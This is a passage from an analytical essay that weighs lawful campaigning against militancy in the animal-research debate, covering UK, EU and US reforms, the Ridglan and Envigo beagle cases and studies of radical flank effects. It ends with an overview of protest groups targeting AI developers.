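Several rules that favoured animals were introduced while SHAC was active, from 1999 to 2014, but there is little sign that SHAC helped bring any of them about. In July 2002, after an inquiry lasting more than a year, a House of Lords committee accepted that some animal research was necessary and recommended more openness and a national centre for the 3Rs. The government opened the National Centre for the Replacement, Refinement and Reduction of Animals in Research in May 2004. The centre funds research into alternatives and advises scientists, but it cannot forbid an experiment.

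Two months later, ministers announced the plan that led to the SOCPA offences. They may have backed the centre to show concern for animals while they acted against militants, in which case SHAC helped the centre indirectly. Only the dates support this, and earlier demand for a centre is a simpler explanation. FRAME had promoted alternatives since 1969, the Lords committee had recommended a centre, and many scientists wanted one.

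The committee also wanted to repeal section 24 of the 1986 Act, which makes it a crime for officials to disclose confidential information about animal experiments. Ministers kept the section and did not consult the public on changing it until 2014. Attacks on named scientists had given them reason to be cautious, so militancy may have delayed a reform that abolitionists who campaigned lawfully wanted.

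Lawful exposure did not always work in these years either. The BUAV sent an undercover investigator into Cambridge's primate laboratories and then challenged the Home Office in court over how it regulated them. In 2007 the High Court found for the government on three of the four issues and for the BUAV on the other, which the government then won on appeal.

The European Union passed the strictest new rules. In 1993 it voted to ban the sale of cosmetics with animal-tested ingredients, but it twice postponed the ban. A 2003 law set firm dates, and the EU ended animal tests of finished cosmetics in 2004 and of their ingredients in 2009, then fully banned the sale of newly tested products in 2013. The BUAV and its European allies lobbied hard for these rules. Campaigners had also persuaded some companies to look for alternatives, beginning in 1980, when the American activist Henry Spira ran newspaper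 ads accusing Revlon of blinding rabbits. Revlon gave Rockefeller University $750,000 to look for a replacement for the rabbit test.

Cosmetics companies could accept a ban more easily than drug companies because they already had thousands of ingredients with a record of safe use. Few people believed that a new lipstick justified blinding a rabbit. The EU passed a ban, wavered, and finally enforced it while campaigners kept pushing, which is good evidence that lawful pressure can end a particular kind of test. But the cosmetics campaign is weak evidence about whether such pressure could end tests that patients might depend on.

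Campaigners had to defend even the cosmetics rules. In 2019 the Home Office began to license tests of some cosmetic ingredients under chemical-safety rules. Cruelty Free International, formerly the BUAV, took it to court and lost in May 2023. Less than two weeks later, ministers stopped issuing new licences for chemicals used only in cosmetics, probably because the publicity had embarrassed the government. This gave the campaigners most of what they wanted.

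The EU also replaced its directive on animal experiments in 2010, and Britain applied the new one from 2013. The new directive made the 3Rs law and extended protection to cephalopods such as octopuses. SHAC probably didn't cause the change, since the European institutions had been working on the revision for years and SHAC never asked for one.

In the United States the law became weaker in one respect. In 2000 the Department of Agriculture settled a lawsuit by agreeing to consider protecting rats, mice and birds under the Animal Welfare Act. Research organisations lobbied against this, and in 2002 Congress excluded those animals from the Act if they are bred for research. SHAC was campaigning there by then, but nothing suggests that it influenced the vote.

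SHAC would have struggled to win new rules on animal experiments because it pressured banks and brokers, which have no power over how laboratories treat animals.

### Phasing out the tests that regulators require

Regulators require most of the safety tests that Huntingdon used to sell. If they accept other methods, demand for animal tests should fall without anyone having to close a laboratory. The US Congress took a large step in this direction in December 2022, when it passed the FDA Modernization Act 2.0, which covers medicines regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It replaced a 1938 requirement for "animal" tests with one for "nonclinical" tests, a term that also covers computer models and experiments on human cells.

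The FDA did not change its own regulations to match, so drug companies still had good reason to submit animal data. In May 2024 the charity Humane World for Animals filed a legal petition asking the agency to adopt non-animal methods faster. In April 2025 the FDA released a roadmap for making animal experiments the exception in drug testing. According to the charity's sister organisation, the Humane World Action Fund (2026), the roadmap adopted several of the petition's recommendations.

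The FDA began with monoclonal antibodies, which are laboratory-made proteins that attach to one chosen target. Many bind only to the human version of the target, so a test on another species can be misleading. The agency planned a pilot programme in which selected companies would use mainly non-animal methods.

Progress since then has been mostly procedural. In March 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on how companies can use the new methods in applications to begin human trials. RAPS (2026), a professional body for people who work in drug regulation, reported that under the draft a company must define its method's purpose, describe the method technically, and show that it is relevant to human biology and suits that purpose. Companies may also use safety data from people who have taken the drug in countries with comparable standards. In April the FDA (2026) announced that it had met its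 key first-year goals, and experts told RAPS that the plan was already having some success, though obstacles remained.

On 21 September the FDA (2026) issued a rule that brings its regulations into line with the 2022 Act. It used a "direct final rule", a shortcut for changes that an agency expects nobody to seriously oppose. The public can comment until 7 December, according to the abolitionist group Rise for Animals in *FDA Wants to Drop “Animal” from Its Rules. Let’s Lock It In* (2026). If the FDA receives significant objections, it must withdraw the rule and start again through the slower ordinary process. Otherwise, the earliest the rule can take effect is 4 February 2027.

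Rise for Animals welcomed the change but noted its limits. The FDA stressed that the rule "does not eliminate or prohibit animal studies" and does not expect it to change what drug companies already do. A later administration could also reverse the rule. The group objects that new methods must be validated before regulators accept them, although animal tests never had to be.

A law would be harder to undo. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FDA Modernization Act 3.0* (2026) would order the FDA to change its regulations, and Rise for Animals says the deadline would be a year after enactment. The Senate passed its own version in December 2025. The House passed its bill on 20 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *House advances Carter’s bipartisan bill to reduce animal testing in drug development* (2026). The House bill had a Republican sponsor and Democratic co-sponsors. The two chambers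 still have to agree on one text.

Other parts of the US government have also acted to reduce animal testing. Vázquez (2026), in *Progress! Animal Testing Reduced Thanks to Federal Rule Changes*, an article for a campaign website, counts more than 20 such actions by the health department, including the closure of the NIH's last in-house beagle laboratory. He reports that the changes could spare hundreds of primates a year, along with more than a million horseshoe crabs, whose blood companies use to check drugs for bacterial contamination. UnchainedTV's *Ridglan Farms Will Shut Down, Releasing Hundreds of Beagles* describes a new NIH office, ORIVA, that promotes methods that don't use animals. Both outlets support the campaigns, and Vázquez's figures for animals spared are forecasts.

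Campaigners deserve some credit for these American changes. They lobbied for the 2022 Act, and a petition made specific recommendations, some of which later appeared in a roadmap. But drug companies wanted cheaper and more reliable tests, scientists had developed better methods, and a health secretary who disliked animal testing took office in 2025. Without the campaigners, the FDA would probably have moved in the same direction, but more slowly.

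Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to work towards phasing out animal testing, and in November 2025 the British government published a strategy for doing so, backed by about £75 million. Regulators are to stop relying on animal tests for skin and eye irritation by the end of 2026, and on mouse tests of Botox's strength by 2027. By 2030, the government wants to cut the use of dogs and primates by at least 35% in studies of how the body absorbs and removes a drug.

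The first of these deadlines is less than a month away. The latest annual figures, for 2025, are too early to show whether the plan is working. Procedures on dogs and primates rose that year. Lawful groups had spent years asking for dated targets, so they can reasonably claim some influence on the strategy. But ministers also presented it as a way to help British companies sell the new methods, and they might have written a similar strategy for that reason alone.

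### Enforcing the law against Envigo

A campaign can also lead to stronger enforcement of an existing law. Envigo, Huntingdon's successor, kept thousands of beagles at a site in Cumberland, Virginia, for sale to laboratories. In 2021 federal inspectors recorded dozens of violations of the Animal Welfare Act there, and a PETA investigator filmed the site undercover. The next spring Virginia passed stricter laws on dog breeders, and in May the federal government sued Envigo and seized the dogs in the worst condition.

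Envigo's new owner, Inotiv, announced in June 2022 that it would close the site, and rescue groups found homes for about 4,000 beagles. WGLR (2025), a Wisconsin radio station, attributes the closure to the extensive welfare violations. Two Envigo companies pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2024, one to break the Animal Welfare Act and the other to break a water-pollution law, and agreed to pay more than $35 million.

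SHAC spent 15 years trying to close Huntingdon, whereas officials closed a beagle farm that was one of the main sites of Huntingdon's successor, Envigo, within about a year of the first bad inspections. The comparison is a little unfair to SHAC, because the farm was a much smaller target than a whole testing company. It is also hard to say how much campaigners contributed to the closure. Inspectors found the violations themselves, but such findings rarely led to a federal lawsuit, and PETA's film made this case difficult for politicians to ignore.

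### The closure of Ridglan Farms

The next case, at Ridglan Farms in Wisconsin, shows more clearly what campaigners added, because officials had known about problems there for years and done little. Ridglan had bred beagles for research since 1966 and was the second-largest such breeder in the United States. Activists entered the farm in 2017, filmed the dogs and took three of them. In 2024 the local group Dane4Dogs and its allies asked a court to appoint a special prosecutor, and former employees testified about what they had seen.

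The judge, Rhonda Lanford, concluded in January 2025 that prosecutors had failed to act on years of documented cruelty, according to IB Madison's *Ridglan Farms to close beagle breeding program*. She put Tim Gruenke, the district attorney of another county, in charge of the investigation. His strongest evidence was that staff who were not veterinarians had operated on the dogs' eyes without anaesthetic. Rise for Animals, quoting his report, says the operations met the legal definition of felony mistreatment.

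Gruenke made a deal instead of bringing charges. In October 2025 Ridglan agreed to surrender its state breeding licence by 1 July 2026. Gruenke reasoned that he could charge a crime but could not shut down a business, so the agreement was "more than I can get out of a criminal prosecution" (FOX6 News, *Wisconsin dog breeder to give up license to avoid criminal charges*, 2025). PBS Wisconsin reports that he also considered that the dogs might be put down.

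The company admitted no fault, according to the Investigative Journalism Bureau's *Controversial dog breeder Ridglan set to release 1,500 dogs*. It could continue selling its roughly 3,000 beagles to laboratories until the deadline, and it kept its federal research licence.

Many activists thought this was too little. In March 2026 a group broke in and took 30 dogs. In April a larger crowd stormed the farm, and police used tear gas and pepper spray and arrested dozens of people. In June, ABC7's *Wisconsin beagle research facility that drew protests is closing* (2026) reported that Ridglan would end all its breeding, sales and research. Big Dog Ranch Rescue, a Florida charity, had bought about 1,500 of the dogs in April and now took charge of the last 475. Ridglan denied mistreating animals, called the dogs "happy" and "healthy", and said it hoped a "years-long harassment campaign" would end.

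The last dogs left on 12 August, bringing the total since the start of May to more than 2,100, according to *Ridglan Farms beagles* (Polcyn, 2026). Polcyn also reported that 47 people charged over the March break-in first appeared in court on 19 October.

The break-ins cannot explain why Ridglan stopped breeding dogs for sale, because the company had agreed to stop five months before the first one. It is less clear why it also gave up research and sold its remaining dogs to rescue groups instead of laboratories. Center for Humane Economy's *Ridglan Farms to Cease Operations* gives a timeline by one of the groups that bought the dogs. That group had opened private talks with Ridglan's lawyer in February, before the break-ins, but the sale came in late April, days after the second one. The break-ins and the publicity may therefore have hurried the company into selling.

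Wayne Pacelle, who runs the Center, wrote that there was "no singular causal factor" and credited the 2022 drug-testing law, the special prosecutor, the negotiators and the protesters. He was a negotiator himself and had reason to emphasize the talks, though he gave the others generous credit. The break-in took 30 dogs, and the purchases and transfers freed about 70 times as many.

The petition is the most likely to have made the difference. Before the judge's ruling, the local prosecutors had not prosecuted Ridglan, and nothing suggests that they were about to. The effect on research may be small, since laboratories can buy beagles elsewhere. Marshall BioResources in New York State, the last large American breeder, keeps more than 20,000 of them, according to the Center's figures.

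### Comparing the routes to reform

The routes differed greatly in speed and in how much would probably have changed without the campaigners. The last column is a judgement based on the evidence above.

| Case | Main route | Time taken | Likely outcome without the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reforms of 1985 | Exposure | 4 years from the Silver Spring raid | A similar law, later or weaker |
| Britain's 1986 Act | Negotiation | 21 years from the first official report | A new law with looser conditions |
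| EU cosmetics ban | Lobbying and pressure from consumers | 20 years from the first vote for a ban | No complete ban, or a much later one |
| FDA rule of 2026 | Lobbying and a legal petition | At least 4 years from the 2022 Act | The same change, more slowly |
| Ridglan's breeding licence | Petition for a prosecutor | About 2 years | Breeding would probably have continued |

The quickest results came where campaigners had evidence that someone was breaking an existing law. Gruenke and the federal government in Virginia both acted without new legislation. Changing the law took longer but affected every laboratory, whereas the Ridglan agreement bound only one company. The evidence that campaigns caused a result also tends to be clearest for the narrowest results, because it is easier to trace their influence on one prosecutor's decision than on an act of Congress with dozens of supporters.

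These cases are mostly successes, so they make lawful campaigning look more effective than it was. Lawful campaigners also failed, especially when they asked for abolition. More than a million people signed the Stop Vivisection petition, which asked the European Union to end animal experiments. In 2015 the European Commission agreed that the experiments should eventually end, but it refused to propose a ban and kept the 2010 directive.

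## Did militants help or harm the moderate critics?

Lawful reformers won most of the new rules on animal experiments, but militants were active for much of the same period and may have affected the reformers' success. Fear of another arson attack might make officials more willing to negotiate with a society that only wants better cages, or it might lead them to suspect everyone who complains about cages of supporting the arsonists. Sociologists call both possibilities "radical flank effects".

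Experiments suggest that militants can make moderates slightly more popular by comparison, as long as the public can tell the two apart. In Britain that was often difficult, and militants also harmed moderate critics in ways that no opinion survey measures.

### Haines and the civil rights movement

The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effects" while studying the American civil rights movement, according to Waging Nonviolence (2022), a magazine written for activists. In *Radical Flank Effects*, Haines defines them as the harm or benefit that radicals' actions bring to the reputation and effectiveness of more moderate groups. The effect is positive when the radicals make the moderates look reasonable, and negative when outsiders blame the whole movement for what the radicals do. Whether a group counts as radical depends on what outsiders consider legitimate. Many white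 Americans once thought the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People was radical, though it worked mainly through lawsuits and lobbying.

In *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*, Haines tested the idea by comparing what seven organisations received from outside sources, such as churches, foundations, companies and government, between 1952 and 1970. He ranked them from the National Urban League, the most moderate, to the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, the most radical. The moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957, whereas it should have fallen if radicals had frightened donors away from the whole movement. The most radical groups lost income after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had increased the moderates' funding.

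The data are poor. Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, points out that 46% of the income figures are estimated or missing. Haines also credited the Black Panthers and the Black Muslims with making moderates more acceptable but did not analyse either group's income. The timing is ambiguous as well, since donors might have given more because they saw police beating peaceful marchers on television. Radicals may adopt harsher tactics because the moderates are already succeeding.

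### How SHAC's militants helped and then ruined the open campaign

In *Deepening the Explanation of Radical Flank Effects*, Ellefsen (2018) applied the idea to SHAC, using interviews with its open organisers and with managers at Huntingdon. He argues that companies, the state and the public each reacted differently to the militants, according to Faunalytics' summary, *Exploring Animal Advocacy And The 'Radical Flank Effect'*.

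The militants were most useful against companies. Many of the firms that left Huntingdon said they left for ethical reasons, but Huntingdon's managers told Ellefsen that the firms mostly feared attacks. The open organisers also recognised how much the campaign owed to its militants. Some thought the violence did harm, but the organisers noted that it made the movement look far more dangerous than it was.

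The state reacted by cracking down, mostly on the open organisers. Public approval of SHAC fell as the violence increased, so the government could act without much opposition. Because of the crackdown, the campaign eventually lost its hold over companies too. As the police made attacks less likely, working for Huntingdon became less dangerous, and some firms went back.

Ellefsen describes a dilemma in which radicals can win what moderates cannot but also bring repression on everyone. SHAC's organisers kept an official distance from the cells so they could deny knowing about the cells' crimes. They did not condemn the crimes, partly out of solidarity. Condemning them would also have reduced the fear the campaign depended on.

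The "moderates" in Ellefsen's account are SHAC's open organisers, who were moderate only compared with people who planted bombs. They wanted to close a company, and some of them went to prison for blackmail. FRAME and the BUAV wanted ministers to change the rules and did not need suppliers to be afraid, so the account offers little evidence about how the violence affected these two groups.

A similar pattern appears in campaigns to overthrow governments or end occupations. In *A Quantitative Reevaluation of Radical Flank Effects within Nonviolent Campaigns*, Tompkins (2015) analysed many such campaigns statistically and found that states were more likely to repress a mainly nonviolent movement if it had a violent wing, and repressed it more harshly. Fewer people then took part, but the violent wing did not necessarily slow the campaign's overall progress. The finding on repression fits what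 happened to SHAC, although a movement against a dictatorship has little in common with one against animal experiments.

### Do extreme tactics cost a movement support?

Psychologists can study public reactions separately from police and corporate ones by giving people different accounts of a protest. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The activist's dilemma*, ran six such experiments on Americans recruited online, with 3,399 participants according to Dolan (2020), in *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support*. The causes included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. In the animal rights experiment, some participants read about activists who broke into a testing laboratory and freed the animals, while others read about a peaceful march outside, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Activist’s Dilemma*.

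In all six experiments, people supported a movement less if it used more extreme tactics. In five, they also supported its central cause less. Participants' own politics made little difference. Feinberg told Dolan that extreme protests against Trump even made people more willing to support him. Participants tended to judge extreme acts immoral, which weakened their emotional connection with the protesters and made them less likely to identify with the movement.

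Activists seem to expect the opposite. Feinberg and his co-authors also surveyed 121 activists, and all but seven were at least "somewhat willing" to take extreme action, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. These activists thought it would win public support. The survey was small and exploratory, but it suggests one reason militants persist with tactics that most people dislike.

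The experiments leave out publicity. Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objects that every participant read about a protest, whereas in real life far more people hear about a blockade than about a march. Ozden has led research on protest at Social Change Lab, which often studies disruptive groups. Suppose 100,000 people hear about a march and 2% become supporters, a gain of 2,000. If two million hear about a blockade and only 1% become supporters, the blockade gains 20,000. But if the blockade instead puts off 1% of them, it loses 20,000, and the publicity has made things worse.

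The objection therefore depends on whether an extreme protest does better than no protest. Five of the six experiments could not test this, because every participant in them read about a protest.

Later research disagrees about the cause but mostly agrees about the protesters themselves:

- *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports an experiment with a control group. Extreme acts, such as damaging infrastructure, reduced support for the activists and for climate policies such as a carbon tax. The more extreme the act, the larger the loss.
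- Nylund and colleagues tested 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in Britain, and found that blockades and spray paint turned people against the activists but not against the wider climate movement or its aims, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025).
- Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* found that disruptive animal rights protests can worsen people's attitudes towards animals in the short term. The group's other research suggests that this backlash does not last.

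### Do moderates gain from the comparison?

A movement might lose support for its militants but gain support for its moderates. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested this in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. In each experiment, participants first read about a group whose tactics were either peaceful or extreme and whose aims were either moderate or radical. They then read about a second group that was always peaceful and always described in the same words, so any difference in how they rated it must have come from what they had read about the first.

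The first experiment, with 1,116 participants, was about animal rights in farming rather than laboratories. Some participants read about a peaceful group and an extreme one that blocked traffic, threw animals' blood and entrails over streets and meat trucks, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. They rated their support for the peaceful group at 5.25 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.01 for the same group among participants who read about two peaceful groups.

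Psychologists often express such a gap as an "effect size", usually written *d*, which is the gap divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. Here the gap is 0.24 and the standard deviation about 1.7, so *d* is about 0.14. If one person were picked at random from each set of participants, the one who had read about the extreme group would give the peaceful group the higher rating about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The second experiment, with 1,656 participants and two climate groups, found almost exactly the same effect size.

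In the animal rights experiment, support for the radical group was 2.99 if it used extreme tactics and 3.94 if it was peaceful, a fall about four times as large as the moderates' gain. Unlike in Feinberg's experiments, people's views on the wider cause did not change. The radical group's tactics affected support for the moderates, but its aims did not.

In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect with more violent radicals. They gave each participant one of three invented newspaper articles about two protest groups. Both groups were peaceful in one article, both were violent in another, and the third had one of each. The researchers could then compare ratings of a peaceful group with and without a violent ally, and ratings of a violent group with and without a peaceful one.

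The first of the two experiments had 485 British participants and concerned a dispute over vegetarian food at a university. Support for the peaceful group was 4.12 out of seven when its ally harassed people and injured a security guard, and 3.36 when both groups were peaceful (an effect size of 0.50). The second experiment had 455 American participants and concerned a campaign against fracking, a method of extracting gas. The peaceful group's gain from having a violent ally was statistically significant only among people who already sympathised with environmental causes. The violent group, which vandalised a mayor's house, did worse beside a peaceful group than beside another violent one.

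Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the British experiment with 127 Americans and found no gain for the moderates. The sample was large enough to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.50, but detecting one of 0.14 would have taken about 1,600 people. The result therefore casts doubt on the large effect but provides almost no evidence about the small one.

| Experiment | Participants | Gain for the moderate group (*d*) | Effect on the radical group |
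|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | 1,116 | About 0.14 | Lost support by using extreme tactics |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | 1,656 | About 0.14 | Lost support by using extreme tactics |
| Dasch and colleagues, university food | 485 | 0.50 | No significant loss beside a peaceful group |
| Dasch and colleagues, fracking | 455 | 0.16, not significant | Lost support beside a peaceful group (0.54) |
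| Kane, university food | 127 | 0.03, not significant | Not reported |

The first two effect sizes are calculated from the published averages.

Researchers have also looked for the effect outside the laboratory. Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, blocked the motorway around London for a week in November 2022. The polling company YouGov questioned 1,741 people just before the blockade and reached 1,415 of them again in the two weeks after it began (Ozden and Ostarek 2023, *Just Stop Oil November 2022 Polling*). Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, found that people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also identified more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, and supported it more.

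This is closer to real life than an invented article, and asking the same people twice makes the comparison more reliable. But the whole country lived through the blockade, so there was no unexposed group for comparison. A United Nations climate summit also took place that month. People who followed the news closely would have heard more about both the summit and Just Stop Oil, and the summit alone might have made them warmer to Friends of the Earth. The blockade was also nonviolent, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of arson or threats.

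### Why the studies disagree

Haines counted donations, Ellefsen looked at contracts and arrests, and the psychologists asked people how much they supported a group. A movement can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, as SHAC did when it frightened banks and lost public support. Which measure matters depends on what a group wants. A moderate critic such as the BUAV, which asks ministers for stricter licences, needs politicians to think the request reasonable and popular, so public opinion matters more to it than it did to SHAC.

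The finding that only tactics matter is useful for abolitionists, because it suggests that a lawful group can look moderate next to arsonists who share its aims. The BUAV, like the Animal Liberation Front, wanted to end all animal experiments, so it could hardly have gained from the comparison if the public had judged groups by their aims.

But this gain depends on people knowing that the radicals and the moderates are separate groups. In the experiments, each group has its own name and a clear description, and participants read about both within minutes. Simpson and colleagues admit that this makes a positive result more likely. They expect the gain to shrink, or even turn into a loss, if opponents convince the public that the two groups are one.

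Opponents of the animal rights movement tried to connect lawful protest with violence. *We must reject extremism* (2010), a post by the pro-animal-research group Speaking of Research, warned that criminal attacks often follow demonstrations at people's homes. It placed a photograph of a bombed abortion clinic in Alabama beside three pictures of animal rights attacks and asked readers, "Can you tell the difference?" The warning had some basis, because SHAC combined home demonstrations with attacks. But readers might easily conclude from the post that anyone who pickets a scientist is close to planting a bomb.

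The effect also depends on what the moderates say about the radicals. In an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, a radical climate group increased support for a more central group only when the central group distanced itself from the radicals' actions, not when it endorsed them. This may explain some of the conflicting results, since most experiments leave out what the groups say about each other.

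None of these experiments made anyone afraid, since reading about an injured security guard puts a participant in no danger. A scientist who finds a firebomb on the doorstep has reason to be afraid, and may well stop talking to the moderates altogether.

### The theft of Gladys Hammond's body

The campaign against Darley Oaks Farm in Staffordshire, where the Hall family bred guinea pigs for medical research, shows how far militants could succeed while disgusting almost everyone. The group Save the Newchurch Guinea Pigs campaigned against the family from 1999. Monaghan and da Silva describe the arson, death threats, hoax bombs and false accusations of paedophilia that the family and its employees faced.

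In October 2004 militants dug up and stole the body of Gladys Hammond, Christopher Hall's mother-in-law, from a village churchyard. Monaghan and da Silva link the theft to the Animal Rights Militia, the name activists had used for the bombings of the 1980s. In August 2005 the family announced it would stop breeding guinea pigs and said it hoped the thieves would now return the body. Police found the remains in woodland in May 2006. That month a court jailed four campaigners for conspiracy to blackmail, three of them for twelve years.

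The campaign had achieved its aim, but the theft may not have been decisive. The family had endured five years of attacks before the theft, and they kept the farm going for ten months afterward. The farm was a small business with few reasons to continue, and nobody outside the family can say which attack persuaded them to close it. Laboratories still needed guinea pigs and could buy them from other breeders.

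Politicians and newspapers condemned the theft. Taking Hammond's body did nothing for any animal, whereas someone might weigh a broken window or a stolen guinea pig against the suffering of laboratory animals. Ministers were already planning the SOCPA offences, and after the theft few people could argue that the threat was exaggerated.

The theft did not discredit every critic of animal research, though, since peers still listened to lawful groups when narrowing that bill a few months later.

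### Pro-Test and the scientists who spoke up

The violence also helped rally public support for animal research. In January 2006 Laurie Pycroft, a sixteen-year-old, came across a SPEAK demonstration in Oxford and held up a placard in favour of the new laboratory. He then founded Pro-Test, and in February several hundred students, scientists and residents marched through Oxford in support of animal research. Tipu Aziz, a neurosurgeon who experimented on monkeys, was one of the researchers who publicly defended it. In May the prime minister, Tony Blair, announced that he would sign an online petition backing animal research.

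Before Pro-Test, researchers had mostly hidden, and only their opponents demonstrated in the streets. Pro-Test made it easier for scientists to defend their work under their own names, and others copied it. Tom Holder, one of its spokesmen, founded Speaking of Research in 2008, and in 2009 David Jentsch led a similar march at UCLA after militants burned his car.

Militant violence was a problem for moderate critics. A welfare group can win a debate about whether a certain test on monkeys is necessary, but Pro-Test's supporters could instead talk about patients who needed treatment and scientists who braved threats, and most people sided with the scientists. Pro-Test would have had much less to say if the only opposition to the Oxford laboratory had come from lawyers and veterinarians. Militants therefore helped to create an organised movement against the lawful critics too. But Oxford had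 many scientists with a strong interest in the new building, and some of them might have organised without the violence.

### What the polls can show

The British poll results described earlier fit a backlash against the militants fairly well, because trust in scientists rose during the SHAC years and support for animal research fell once the movement was quieter. However, the polls do not cover whether militants changed people's opinion of welfare groups.

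Two polls are a weak basis for a theory, however, and trust was still low in 1999, after more than twenty years of sabotage. The undercover film from Huntingdon had probably hurt the reputation of laboratories more than all the bombs had helped it.

The public still wanted reform, since participants in the 2013 consultation wanted roughly the outside scrutiny that moderate critics were asking for. Militants may have increased support for animal research without reducing support for better oversight. That result is tolerable for a welfare group but a defeat for an abolitionist society, because the public had become more willing to accept what the society wanted to end.

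### What distance cost, and what it gained

Moderate groups had trouble distancing themselves from militants partly because their own supporters disagreed. *An Attitude Survey of Animal Rights Activists* reports that 402 people who had attended a rally in Washington were sharply divided over laboratory break-ins, and that nearly half thought animal research should not be the movement's main concern. A society would have angered some of its members whether it praised break-ins or condemned them all.

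When the BUAV expelled the ALF's Supporters Group from its offices in 1984, it gave up a link to some of the movement's most committed people. But it could then present itself to ministers and judges as a lawful body, which probably helped in its later lobbying and court cases. The BUAV might have done as well without the expulsion, since it had good lawyers and evidence from its own investigators.

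Clive Hollands and Douglas Houghton had less to disown, because they had always wanted to negotiate. The reformers sent in their joint proposals, and the government promised a new law, before the bombs of 1985 and 1986. That timing weakens the argument that the bombs made ministers keener to deal with them, which would be a positive radical flank effect of the kind Haines described.

SHAC officially distanced itself from the attacks, but this did not protect its organisers in court, because judges looked at what they did. SPEAK's denials also became less credible when one of its founders went to prison. Other groups that truthfully denied involvement were then probably less likely to be believed.

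Moderates can distance themselves from militants and still share their complaint. Climate Matters' *How (radical) protest affects publics*, a university blog post about climate protest, suggests that radical and moderate groups can both gain by emphasising the same grievances. A welfare society could repeat what the Pennsylvania tapes had shown about the baboons and still condemn the burglary in which the tapes were taken. This is harder after a grave robbery, which produces no evidence about how guinea pigs are treated.

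Militants harmed even groups that condemned every attack, because fear for the safety of named scientists gave ministers a reason to keep the secrecy rule that lawful critics wanted to repeal.

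## What does activism aimed at AI developers look like?

Activism against AI developers is mostly lawful and almost entirely nonviolent. Its supporters sign statements, sue, lobby and march, and a few block doorways or go on hunger strike. The main protest groups date only from 2023 and 2024, and nothing like the Animal Liberation Front seems to have formed. The groups condemned the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026 but still had to defend themselves after it.

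### Statements, lawsuits and lobbying

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking companies to pause AI development. More than 1,000 technology leaders and experts signed it, according to the journalist Farahn Morgan (2026). Within months the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind acknowledged a risk of human extinction comparable to that from pandemics or nuclear war.

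AI's critics often quote developers' own warnings about AI, whereas campaigners against Huntingdon had no comparable statements to quote. Ban RSI (2026) is a campaign against recursive self-improvement, which means AI building more powerful AI. Its website displays Altman's remark that the worst case is "lights out for all of us" next to a passage from Anthropic's investor prospectus that discusses existential risks.

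Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November 2026 prompted another statement, which the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the day before. It called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). In *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, Davis (2026) reported that many prominent "accelerationists", who want AI to advance faster, also backed it. The signatures are therefore weak evidence of support for a pause, since an accelerationist and a safety researcher can agree that a company is being disingenuous and still want opposite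 things from it.

On 12 November Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The BUAV could sue the Home Office over how it licensed animal experiments, but American critics of AI have no similar licensing law to enforce, which is probably one reason they are suing the companies themselves.

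ControlAI mainly tries to influence politicians. It grew out of an AI start-up in 2023, runs advertising campaigns and does not organise demonstrations. Its most notable achievement, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, was persuading British MPs and peers to sign a statement on the risk of extinction.

The table compares the groups and campaigns that feature most in the events of 2025 and 2026.

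| Group | Main demand | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Political action on the risk of extinction | Advertising and lobbying |
| PauseAI | A temporary pause in training the most powerful general AI systems | Lobbying and lawful demonstrations |
| Ban RSI | No use of AI more powerful than today's to do AI research | Rallies |
| Stop AI | A permanent international ban on AI that matches or surpasses human abilities | Blockades and other nonviolent lawbreaking |
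| QuitGPT, with the climate group Sunrise Movement | Politicians should "Dump Big Tech" | Protests, including an occupation |

Ban RSI has the most precise demand. Companies could still use today's models for research, and could use stronger ones for safety work that clearly does not make AI more powerful. They would have to fit stronger models with safeguards against use in other AI research, as they already do against hacking, and then test those safeguards. The campaign says it is not asking any company to pause alone. Its demand is closer to the welfare position on animal research than to the abolitionist one, because it accepts the activity within limits. But its organisers would prefer a full coordinated pause, much like the abolitionists who wanted to end animal research but often asked for the same reforms as welfare groups.

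### Why PauseAI and Stop AI parted

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 and took the name from the Future of Life Institute's letter. The institute is now the group's largest single funder, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). PauseAI has chapters in several countries. Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who previously worked on wild animal welfare at a think tank, leads a separate organisation, PauseAI US.

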